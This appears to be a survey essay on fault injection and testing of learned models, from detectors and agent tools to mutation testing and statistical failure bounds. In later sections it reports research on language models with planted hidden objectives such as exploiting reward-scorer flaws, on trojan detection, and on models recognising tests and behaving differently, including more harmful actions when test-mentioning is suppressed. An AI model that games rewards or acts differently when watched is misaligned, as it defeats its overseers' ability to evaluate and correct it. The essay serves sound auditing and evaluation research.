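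This kind of injection doesn't measure how often the detector makes the errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose estimating this rate from recorded drives, sorted by conditions such as weather, type of vehicle and road layout. They argue that engineers don't need to know why the detector misses an obstacle, and that identifying every triggering condition may be neither feasible nor necessary. This is a reasonable way to avoid having to explain a neural network's mistakes, but it makes the safety argument depend on the recordings. If no recorded drive contains an overturned lorry, the estimate doesn't include how often the detector misses one.

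### Unreliable tools

An agent's tools are ordinary software, so testers can break them in much the same ways as other software. Gupta's benchmark also does this. At its medium setting, 15–20% of tool calls go wrong, for example by timing out, hitting a usage limit or returning only part of the data. Agents that simply alternate between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while agents that also reflect on their failures recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that the simpler design copes better, but with so few faults, chance could explain the difference.

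*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a more tightly controlled experiment. A program first runs an agent with working tools and records every tool response. It then reruns the agent on the same task, replaying the recorded responses but changing exactly one of them. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, the program passes it to the real tool. A developer can add a safeguard and repeat the run with the identical fault to see whether the safeguard helps.

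The recorded run keeps everything else equal, but it doesn't define correct behaviour. Mazumder and Lia defined that with a rule for each type of fault. After a timeout, the agent must report that it has no result. If a tool returns old data, the agent must say that the data may be out of date. These rules form a small specification, which learned models usually lack. People can write them because they know which faults they injected.

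The researchers used 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios for each, and tested five agents.

| Agent | Tool errors (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Security (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini, in each of two set-ups | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Overall, the agents passed 92% of the tests with tool errors and 92% of the security tests, which included hidden instructions. They passed under 48% of the tests with bad data, where the tool seemed to work but its response was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, about 1.21 billion, along with the year. Two agents noticed and gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion, but the other three presented the census figure as current.

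Retrying failed calls raised Llama's score on timeouts from three out of ten to ten out of ten. The injected fault affects only one call, so a second attempt reaches a working tool. A longer outage would be a harder test. On stale data, Llama passed only three or four scenarios out of ten, whichever safeguard was used. Retrying doesn't help when the first response looked fine. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and regard their findings as a hypothesis. They injected only one fault at a time, so they didn't test how agents handle one fault after another.

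### Lost and shortened messages

Agents that work in teams also depend on each other's messages. In the largest of these experiments, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026) ran teams on 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work. They used three models and three ways of organising the team, and repeated everything three times. Their program intercepted messages between agents and could delete, delay, shorten or corrupt a message, or replace it with an old one. In the baseline runs, the same program passed messages on unchanged.

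The program applied 15,882 faults, and 80.2% of those runs failed. Some would have failed anyway, so a better measure counts only tasks that the same team completed without a fault. In the chain layout, a planner instructed a worker, whose evidence went to a verifier and then to a final decision-maker. Faults caused 96.5–97.2% of the counted tasks to fail in this layout, and teams with a supervisor did equally badly. In the third layout, the worker also sent its evidence straight to the decision-maker, and faults caused 36.8–61.6% of the counted tasks to fail, depending on the model.

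Changing the layout helped much more than changing the model. On a matched set of runs, switching to the layout with the extra path rescued 19.3–27.0% of the failures, while switching models rescued 0.2–4.5%. Much of this difference comes from the experiment's design. The extra path carried a copy of the evidence from before the point of injection, so most of the faults couldn't affect it. As with the three units and their voter, the extra path helps only against faults that don't also affect it. When Zhou and colleagues let a fault reach every path in a smaller test, all 18 runs failed, even with their best protection in place.

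A lost message did less harm if the agents could get the information again. In website administration tasks, a worker repeatedly looked up tables, and the program deleted one of the results. A later table arrived in 82 of 110 such runs with a DeepSeek model, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

Failures caused by shortened messages were the hardest to notice. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by shortened messages gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, compared with 20.7% overall. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence, but the team's final answer was still correct. Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the answer lacked the required support, so their failure rates include runs with correct answers.

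Comparisons with a baseline are less reliable when teams of agents behave differently from run to run. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Delaying a single model call by one second lengthened the whole run by an average of 48 seconds, and delaying one message by a second lengthened it by 59. The researchers attribute this to effects that spread through later steps. But a pause doesn't change the text that any agent reads, and ordinary variation between runs may explain much of the added time. The median increases were only about 14 seconds for the model call and 7 for the message, so a few very long runs probably raised the averages.

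To remove as much of this variation as they could, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, ran five agent applications on one small model, always taking its most probable output, and paired each of 250 faulty runs with a clean run on the same input. They wanted to know whether the faults could be diagnosed from the logs. The best model they tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault in 24.8% of cases, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten types. It almost never recognised a bypassed safety check, which leaves a log entry showing that the check passed.

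Zhang and colleagues explicitly separate injected faults from the model's own reasoning errors, and pair the runs so that they can attribute the problem to the surroundings. That is sensible if the aim is to test diagnosis, but it excludes failures in which every tool and message works and the model does the wrong thing.

### Defects in the training process

Programmers have long used deliberate defects to judge their tests. They copy a working program many times, put one small mistake in each copy, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and run the tests on all of them. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if any test gives a different result than it did on the original program. Tests that kill most mutants will probably catch real mistakes too.

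*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted mutation testing to neural networks. It defined 16 operators, or rules for making mutants. Eight change the training data or training program, so the network must be retrained. The other eight change the trained network directly, somewhat like the bit flips in hardware tests, and need much less computation.

| Where the defect goes | What the operators do |
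|---|---|
| Training data | Repeat examples, mislabel them, leave some out, change their order, or add noise |
| Training program | Remove a layer, add a layer, or remove a layer's activation functions, which let a network compute more than weighted sums |
| Weights and neurons | Change weights at random, shuffle the weights leading into a neuron, block a neuron's output, reverse its sign, or swap two neurons |
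| Layers of the finished network | Switch off a layer, add one, or remove its activation functions |

The usual score, the share of mutants killed, is of little use here. A large set of test pictures will almost always include one that a mutant gets wrong, so nearly every mutant dies. Ma and colleagues instead count, for each mutant, the classes in which at least one test picture exposes a mistake:

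score = (classes exposed, added up over all mutants) / (number of mutants × number of classes).

Suppose a network that reads the ten digits has three mutants. The tests expose mistakes in six digits for the first mutant, three for the second and none for the third. The tests kill two of the three mutants, but their score is 9/30, or 30%.

To check whether better test sets score higher, Ma and colleagues compared sets of pictures drawn evenly from all classes with sets of the same size in which about 80% came from one class. The even sets scored higher on all three networks. This is a fairly easy check to pass, because a set with few pictures of most classes has few chances to expose mistakes on those classes.

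Like Chai and colleagues in their hardware tests, Ma and colleagues use only test items that the original network gets right. This leaves out more than a fifth of the test photos for one of their networks.

Another difficulty is that a retrained mutant may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the defect, as with the 50 ResNet-50 networks. One of the operators only changes the order of the training examples, which hardly seems a mistake. Testers can account for unrelated differences by training several networks with the defect and several without, then comparing the two groups, but this multiplies the amount of training.

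Ma and colleagues stress that their operators are not meant to imitate human mistakes. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021), by contrast, defines 35 operators based on faults that developers really made. Such faults include the wrong learning rates and unsuitable loss functions in the programs that Kim and colleagues collected. A later account of the tool, *DeepCrime* (2023), reports that 24 of the operators worked. Their mutants could be killed, but not trivially, and the resulting scores were more sensitive to the quality of the test data than those of earlier methods.

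Even realistic mutants cover only mistakes in the training process. A network that learned to recognise bears by the snow around them may have come from a flawless program and correctly labelled photos. An operator that removes training examples could imitate this failure if the tester chose the right ones to remove, such as every photo of a bear on grass, but the tester would already have to suspect that the background matters.

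### Planted behaviours

A tester who does suspect such a rule can deliberately train it into a network and check whether a testing method reveals it. Dunn and colleagues did this with eight image classifiers. For one of them, they collected photos of castles and palaces and labelled each "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, whatever the building was. After training, they confirmed on separate photos that the network had learned the bias.

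They then generated 200 failing pictures for each network with the method described earlier. They counted a picture as revealing the planted rule if the network labelled a palace a "castle" when its sky became cloudier. The table gives the results for six of the eight, with one figure for each direction of the change.

| What the network learned to use | Pictures that revealed it |
|---|---|
| Strong or weak colours, for alps and volcanoes | 94% and 88% |
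| Clear or cloudy sky, for palaces and castles | 67% and 73% |
| Snow or grass, for wolves and huskies | 68% and 36% |
| Leaves or no leaves, for oranges and lemons | 69% and 11% |
| Side of the handle, for coffee mugs and cups | 15% and 16% |
| Direction of slope, for screwdrivers and pens | 21% and 9% |

Dunn and colleagues argue that tests based on tiny pixel changes or artificial fog would have scored zero, because neither can move a handle or clear a sky. Even a low percentage may alert a tester, since a few pictures can reveal the pattern. But the team judged the pictures themselves and knew what to look for. Someone who had never heard of the mug handles might not notice them in 15% of the pictures.

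Another possible explanation for the low scores, which Dunn and colleagues suspect, is that some networks learned a feature that happened to go with the intended rule instead of the rule itself. If so, the testers were only partly right about what they had planted. The team also tested EfficientNet-B4, in which nobody had planted anything, and the failing pictures did not point to any simple rule about skies or handles. They concluded that this network relied mainly on features that make no sense to people.

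Researchers have since planted behaviours in language models and asked others to find them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated scorers that developers use to reward language models. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three discovered its objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, while the successful teams could also examine its weights and training data.

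The exercise involved only one model and four teams, so it shows that such an audit can succeed but doesn't give a reliable success rate. *AuditBench* (2026) turns it into a repeatable test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The auditor is a language-model agent that questions a model over several turns, using the tools the researchers give it, and then must name the hidden behaviour. Because the researchers know the right answer for each model, they can compare tools fairly. The agent did best with tools that prompt the model from outside, supported by additional software, rather than tools that examine the model's internal workings.

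This seems to contradict the earlier exercise, in which only the team restricted to prompts failed. But the human teams could search the training data for clues, which is different from inspecting a network's activations. An automated auditor may also use an internal tool less well than a specialist would. This ranking of tools therefore applies to a particular auditor and set of planted behaviours.

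In all these exercises, the testers have a record of what they planted and can check the auditors' findings against it. This solves the oracle problem and makes planted behaviours attractive for measuring auditors. The exercises do not show whether the auditors would also find behaviours that arose by accident in ordinary training.

### Causes, effects and circumstances

Fog, missed frames and wrong labels enter at different points in the chain that leads to a failure. A wrong label can cause a bad model, a missed frame is an effect of a problem in the detector, and fog is a condition in which an existing weakness does harm. The injections also test different things, and only some test the model.

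| Injection | Role in the chain of events | What it tests | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog or a reworded request | Circumstance | The trained model | The original input and its known answer |
| Missed detections | Effect | The system that uses the model's output | The same drive with correct detections |
| Failed tools and lost messages | Effect of a fault elsewhere, and a circumstance for the agent | The agent and the software around it | A run with working tools and messages |
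| Mislabelled data or a missing layer | Cause | The set of tests | The original network |
| A planted behaviour | Effect, which the testers produce by whatever training works | The auditors | The testers' record of what they planted |

Of the methods in the table, only injecting a circumstance can catch a mistake that the finished model already makes. The three agents that reported India's 2011 population as current had a weakness before anybody tampered with the tool, and the stale figure exposed it. Mutants and planted behaviours can't do this directly, because they add a defect to a copy of the model. They can only show whether a set of tests or a team of auditors is worth using on the real model.

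Injecting effects doesn't reveal how often they occur, but testers can measure that separately. Suppose the car in the braking example comes upon a stationary obstacle in heavy rain once every 5,000 kilometres, and that in tests with rainy recordings the detector misses the first 14 frames or more on one approach in 2,000. The car will then hit an obstacle in heavy rain about once in

5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million kilometres.

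The limit of 14 frames comes from injecting errors, the rate of one in 2,000 from testing the detector in rain, and the 5,000 kilometres from driving records. Every other condition, such as low sun or snow, needs its own figures. The calculated risk leaves out any condition that nobody thought of, even if it causes many crashes.

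## What does passing a fault-injection test show about a learned model?

In the AgentCheck experiment, agents running on Gemini passed all 40 tests with tool errors. This is good evidence that they can handle the errors Mazumder and Lia wrote, each of which affected a single call. Whether they would do as well in an office depends on how closely the injected faults resemble those that occur in real use, which is called representativeness.

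Even in ordinary software, injected faults can be quite unrepresentative of the bugs that remain in the finished product. Natella and Cotroneo (2013) report more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*. They used an established method that imitates common programming mistakes. Up to 72% of the injected faults were unrepresentative because the systems' regression tests, which programmers rerun after each change, consistently caught them. Programmers would have fixed such bugs before release. Natella and Cotroneo therefore propose automatically removing these faults before the experiment starts.

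### Counting the bugs that remain

Unrepresentative faults can badly distort an estimate. In the 1970s, programmers began planting known bugs in their programs to estimate how many unknown ones were left, a technique called fault seeding. They borrowed the idea from an American air-defence network, which showed radar operators fake aircraft to keep them alert.

Suppose somebody plants 100 bugs in a program, and testers find 80 of them along with 40 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the testers have found 80% of the natural bugs too. The program then had

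40 / 0.8 = 50

natural bugs, and 10 are left. But if natural bugs are half as easy to find, the testers have found only 40% of them. The program then had 40 / 0.4 = 100 natural bugs, and 60 are left. The testers would see the same counts in either case, so they can't tell from their results which estimate is right.

| Chance of finding a natural bug, compared with a planted one | Natural bugs found | Natural bugs in all | Natural bugs left |
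|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as high | 100% | 40 | 0 |
| Equal | 80% | 50 | 10 |
| Half as high | 40% | 100 | 60 |
| A quarter as high | 20% | 200 | 160 |

The simple estimate could be far off. If routine tests would catch 72 of the 100 planted bugs, in line with the 72% figure, and the testers found all of those, they found only 8 of the other 28, or 29%. If natural bugs resemble those 28, the 40 that the testers found are 29% of a total of 140, and 100 are left.

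One way to make injected faults more realistic is to learn from real ones. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* compares the rule-based tool with two language models trained on 5,007 bugs that developers had left in real Python programs. On the 37 OpenStack functions that all three altered, the rule-based faults caused visible failures in 19, and the language models' faults in 18 and 22. Even on these functions, the language models' faults caused more of the catastrophic failures, which were crashes at start-up.

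Developers would probably notice and fix a start-up crash before release, so training on real bugs doesn't guarantee representative faults. These results concern ordinary software, where people can at least compare injected bugs with a long record of real ones.

### Do mutants resemble real faults?

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) made this comparison for neural networks. The study collected 86 reproducible real faults, each with a corrected version. Of these, 67 were mistakes in training programs, such as an unsuitable loss function, and 19 were problems in training data, such as duplicates or missing values.

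The researchers made two kinds of mutant from each corrected version. They used DeepCrime to put a defect in the data or training program before training the network, and a successor to DeepMutation to alter a trained network, for example by shuffling some of its weights. They used five trained copies of each original and faulty network because training varies from run to run.

A test input exposes a mutant if the original network gets it right and the mutant gets it wrong. The researchers used the same rule for real faults and then calculated two scores:

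coupling = inputs that expose both / inputs that expose the mutant

similarity = inputs that expose both / inputs that expose either.

For example, suppose four pictures expose a mutant, nine expose the real fault, and three expose both. The coupling is 3/4, or 0.75, so most pictures that reveal the mutant also reveal the fault. The similarity is only 3/10, or 0.3, because six of the nine pictures that expose the fault don't expose the mutant. In the study, each input counted in proportion to how many of the five copies it exposed.

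Mutants made before training had a higher median coupling than those made after training for 56 of the 86 faults, and a higher median similarity for 64, counting ties in their favour. Most types of defect introduced before training had a median coupling above 0.5, and the highest was about 0.6. Their median similarity was about 0.15 to 0.25, while every type of defect introduced after training had a median similarity below 0.2. Both kinds of mutant were worst at imitating faults in the data.

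Mutants made before training are more realistic than those made by altering a finished network, but a test set that exposes them can still miss much of what a real fault does. They also take longer to make because the network must be retrained, which earlier studies found to be roughly 60 to 150 times slower than altering a finished one.

Some test sets couldn't expose any faults. In one of the 86 cases, for example, the faulty and corrected networks both classified every test item correctly, so both scores were zero. Ahmed and colleagues recommend checking for this problem before making mutants.

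The real faults may also be unrepresentative. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier finding that researchers could reproduce only about 3% of the deep-learning faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow. The networks had between 3 and 29 layers, and all the faults came from the training program or its data. The study therefore doesn't show whether any mutant resembles a network that learned to detect snow from a correct program and correctly labelled photos.

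*Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed and Makedonski, 2026) scores mutants on realism and on how hard they are to expose, to reduce the work that mutation testing takes. The two qualities were largely independent, so the hard-to-expose mutants that testers often prefer may be nothing like real faults.

The researchers used three collections of faults to choose types of defect that often scored well on both measures, then tested this selection on a fourth. The selection reduced the number of mutants from 4,939 to 2,194 and raised the share that scored well on both measures from 22.1% to 26.6%. Typical realism barely changed. The number of mutants that scored well on both fell by nearly half, from about 1,090 to about 580. The selection mainly saves computing time, which is useful because generating and analysing mutants of one small digit-reading network can take more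 than 123 hours.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Researchers can't measure the realism of planted behaviours in the same way, because they have no equivalent collection of accidental ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this lack as a reason for planting behaviours, since the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown. Researchers can still check whether planting leaves clues that an accidental behaviour would lack.

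Sometimes the way a fault is planted makes it easier to find. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in language models by training them on invented documents. Auditors could often discover a fact by asking whether the model had any "surprising beliefs", because the documents had described the facts as surprising. Some models with planted faults reveal what they have learned when asked. *AuditBench* considers such models trivial to detect and poor stand-ins for concealed misbehaviour, so it uses models trained to resist direct questions.

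Activations can also contain clues. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 planted models. The researchers fed random web text to each model and to its version from before planting, then averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. This difference often revealed the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated. When they added the difference back to a model trained to express a love of cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote "a cozy cat coffee".

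An auditing agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the clue. The researchers suspect that the clue comes from training on too narrow a subject, and they doubt that narrowly trained models are realistic substitutes for models with broader training.

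Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a habit matters. They planted three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian dishes in conversations about food, in small language models. They used seven training methods and adjusted each until the habit appeared about equally often. They then looked for the habit with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

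On average, the oracle's answers led to the right habit 41.1% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the researchers had worked the habit into the model's ordinary training instead of adding it afterwards. This suggests that habits from ordinary training may be much harder to find than the usual planted ones. But the models had only about a billion weights, and the ranking of the other methods changed with the habit, the model and the auditing tool. Contrary to the earlier result, mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably make habits harder to find.

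Planting a behaviour in a model can also damage the model in ways that make the behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Training these models to answer only "yes" or "no" had made them worse at conversation, and an auditor who asked one for its reasons might get none. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a method that did less damage. One tool for translating activations into words tended to improve more at revealing the rule in models that regained more general ability.

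An auditor's score on planted behaviours is therefore hard to convert into a score on accidental ones. In the fault-seeding example, the estimate of remaining bugs depended on how hard natural bugs are to find compared with planted ones. Nobody knows the relative difficulty for language models, and it appears to vary with the training method, the behaviour and the auditor's tools.

A record of the faults somebody planted in a model also doesn't show that it has no others. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence programme in which teams built detectors for trojans, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger activates. In nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half the teams wrongly flagged the same 4–14% of the models without planted trojans.

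Some of these models may have learned shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues say they would need further analysis to establish this. Other properties of the models, such as heavier training against adversarial examples, may instead have caused the detectors' warnings. If the shortcuts were real, the scoring counted correct warnings as false alarms. The record of planted behaviours would then have the same weakness as a golden run, since it treats any behaviour that nobody planted as healthy.

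### Models that recognise a test

Testers also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. This assumption is safe for an image classifier that receives the same photo in both settings, but a language model may receive clues that it is in a test, and it may answer differently because of them.

Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple statistical probe on the activations of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe identified the test more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

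It is less clear how much this recognition changes behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations so that it was less likely to mention being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. Such an adjustment can disturb other features, so the change may not be due to test recognition alone. Bharadwaj summarises research by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models mention being tested more often and that this makes them look safer than they are.

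Other results suggest smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that inserting or removing remarks about being tested in open models' written reasoning changed their answers little, if at all. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% under different conditions.

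These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the model and on the kind of test it recognises. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries. Averaging the two cases could hide most of the difference. But requests that look like ability tests may also be less alarming, which would make the model more likely to comply anyway.

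Removing a remark from the reasoning also doesn't necessarily remove the recognition behind it. To study silent recognition, researchers have used a model trained to add type hints to its Python code only during tests. Type hints label the kinds of data a program handles. When they appear in an answer that doesn't mention a test, they are a visible sign of recognition, but this method depends on another planted behaviour.

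Another reason to make injected faults realistic is that an agent may suspect a test if a tool fails in a way that real tools never do. Agents can also make the dangerous mistake of treating a real situation as a test, as Anthropic models did when they took real computers for part of an exercise.

### Testing without a fault model

Testers don't have to choose which faults to inject if they instead sample inputs from real use and count the failures. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* defends this approach for design faults, arguing that the same probabilistic measures suit both design and physical faults.

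The inputs on which a model fails form its failure region. The probability of failure is the probability that an input from ordinary use falls in that region, so it depends on how often those inputs occur, not on how many there are. A single common question that a chatbot always gets wrong may add a lot to its failure rate. Strange pictures that no camera will ever take add nothing to an image model's failure rate, even if it fails on a million of them.

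Suppose a model fails with probability p on each input, and testers try n inputs drawn independently from ordinary use. The chance that they see no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To get a 95% upper bound, they look for the failure rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

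After 300 trials without a failure, testers can put an upper bound of about 1% on the model's failure rate, and after 3,000 the bound is about 0.1%. A model with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The true rate may be far lower than the bound.

This calculation requires no list of faults and no explanation of how the model works. Even a shortcut that nobody suspects is counted in proportion to how often it causes failures. But the method requires many trials when failures must be rare. To support a failure rate of one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

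Testers must also judge every result. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need more than 8,300 hours to check three million answers, or over four years of full-time work. An automatic checker is faster, but it must miss almost no failures.

Some safety-critical systems have stricter requirements. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but also states that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate this way.

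### When the bound no longer holds

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, and consecutive video frames are not independent. Take the detector that sees nine out of ten obstacles in every frame and misses the tenth in all of them. If testers record ten approaches with 300 frames each, the detector has about a one-in-three chance of getting all 3,000 frames right. Treating each frame as a separate trial would give a bound of 0.1%, although the detector misses 10% of obstacles. Treating each approach as one trial gives a much weaker but defensible bound of about 26%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30%, because it is less accurate for so few trials.)

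The bound also depends on where the inputs came from. Suppose testers test the fog-blind pedestrian detector in a town where one picture in 10,000 is foggy. It has about a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 trials, and the resulting bound of 0.1% is correct for that town. On the coast, where 20% of pictures are foggy, the same detector's failure rate is 200 times that bound.

Testers can sometimes adjust the bound for a new place. If no kind of input becomes more than ten times as common there, the failure rate can't rise more than tenfold, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. In this example, fog becomes 2,000 times as common, so the adjusted bound is 200%, which is useless. If the new place has inputs that could never have occurred in the old one, there is no factor to multiply by.

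Trials of one network also can't establish a bound for another, even if the two differ only in their random seed, as the 50 ResNet-50 networks did. Developers who retrain a model therefore need new trials, or a good argument that the change can't have made the model worse. A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in use, which would invalidate the bound even if the testers sampled their inputs perfectly.

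The bound doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the inputs. If only one input in a billion causes a failure, a model has a 99.7% chance of passing three million random trials, but an attacker who finds one such input can send it every time. Attackers can create such inputs by gradually changing pixels, as in adversarial examples, or by hiding instructions in the input. Testers can measure how well a model resists particular attacks, but the result doesn't cover other attacks.

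Fault injection can help where random sampling would take too long, because testers can create a rare situation instead of waiting for it. In the earlier braking example, the car met a stationary obstacle in heavy rain once every 5,000 kilometres, and the detector missed the first 14 frames or more on one approach in 2,000. To support that miss rate with the 3/n rule, testers would need about 6,000 approaches without such a miss, which would take 30 million kilometres of ordinary driving. They could stage all 6,000 on a test track with artificial rain, but the result would apply to the road only if artificial rain were as difficult for the detector as real rain.
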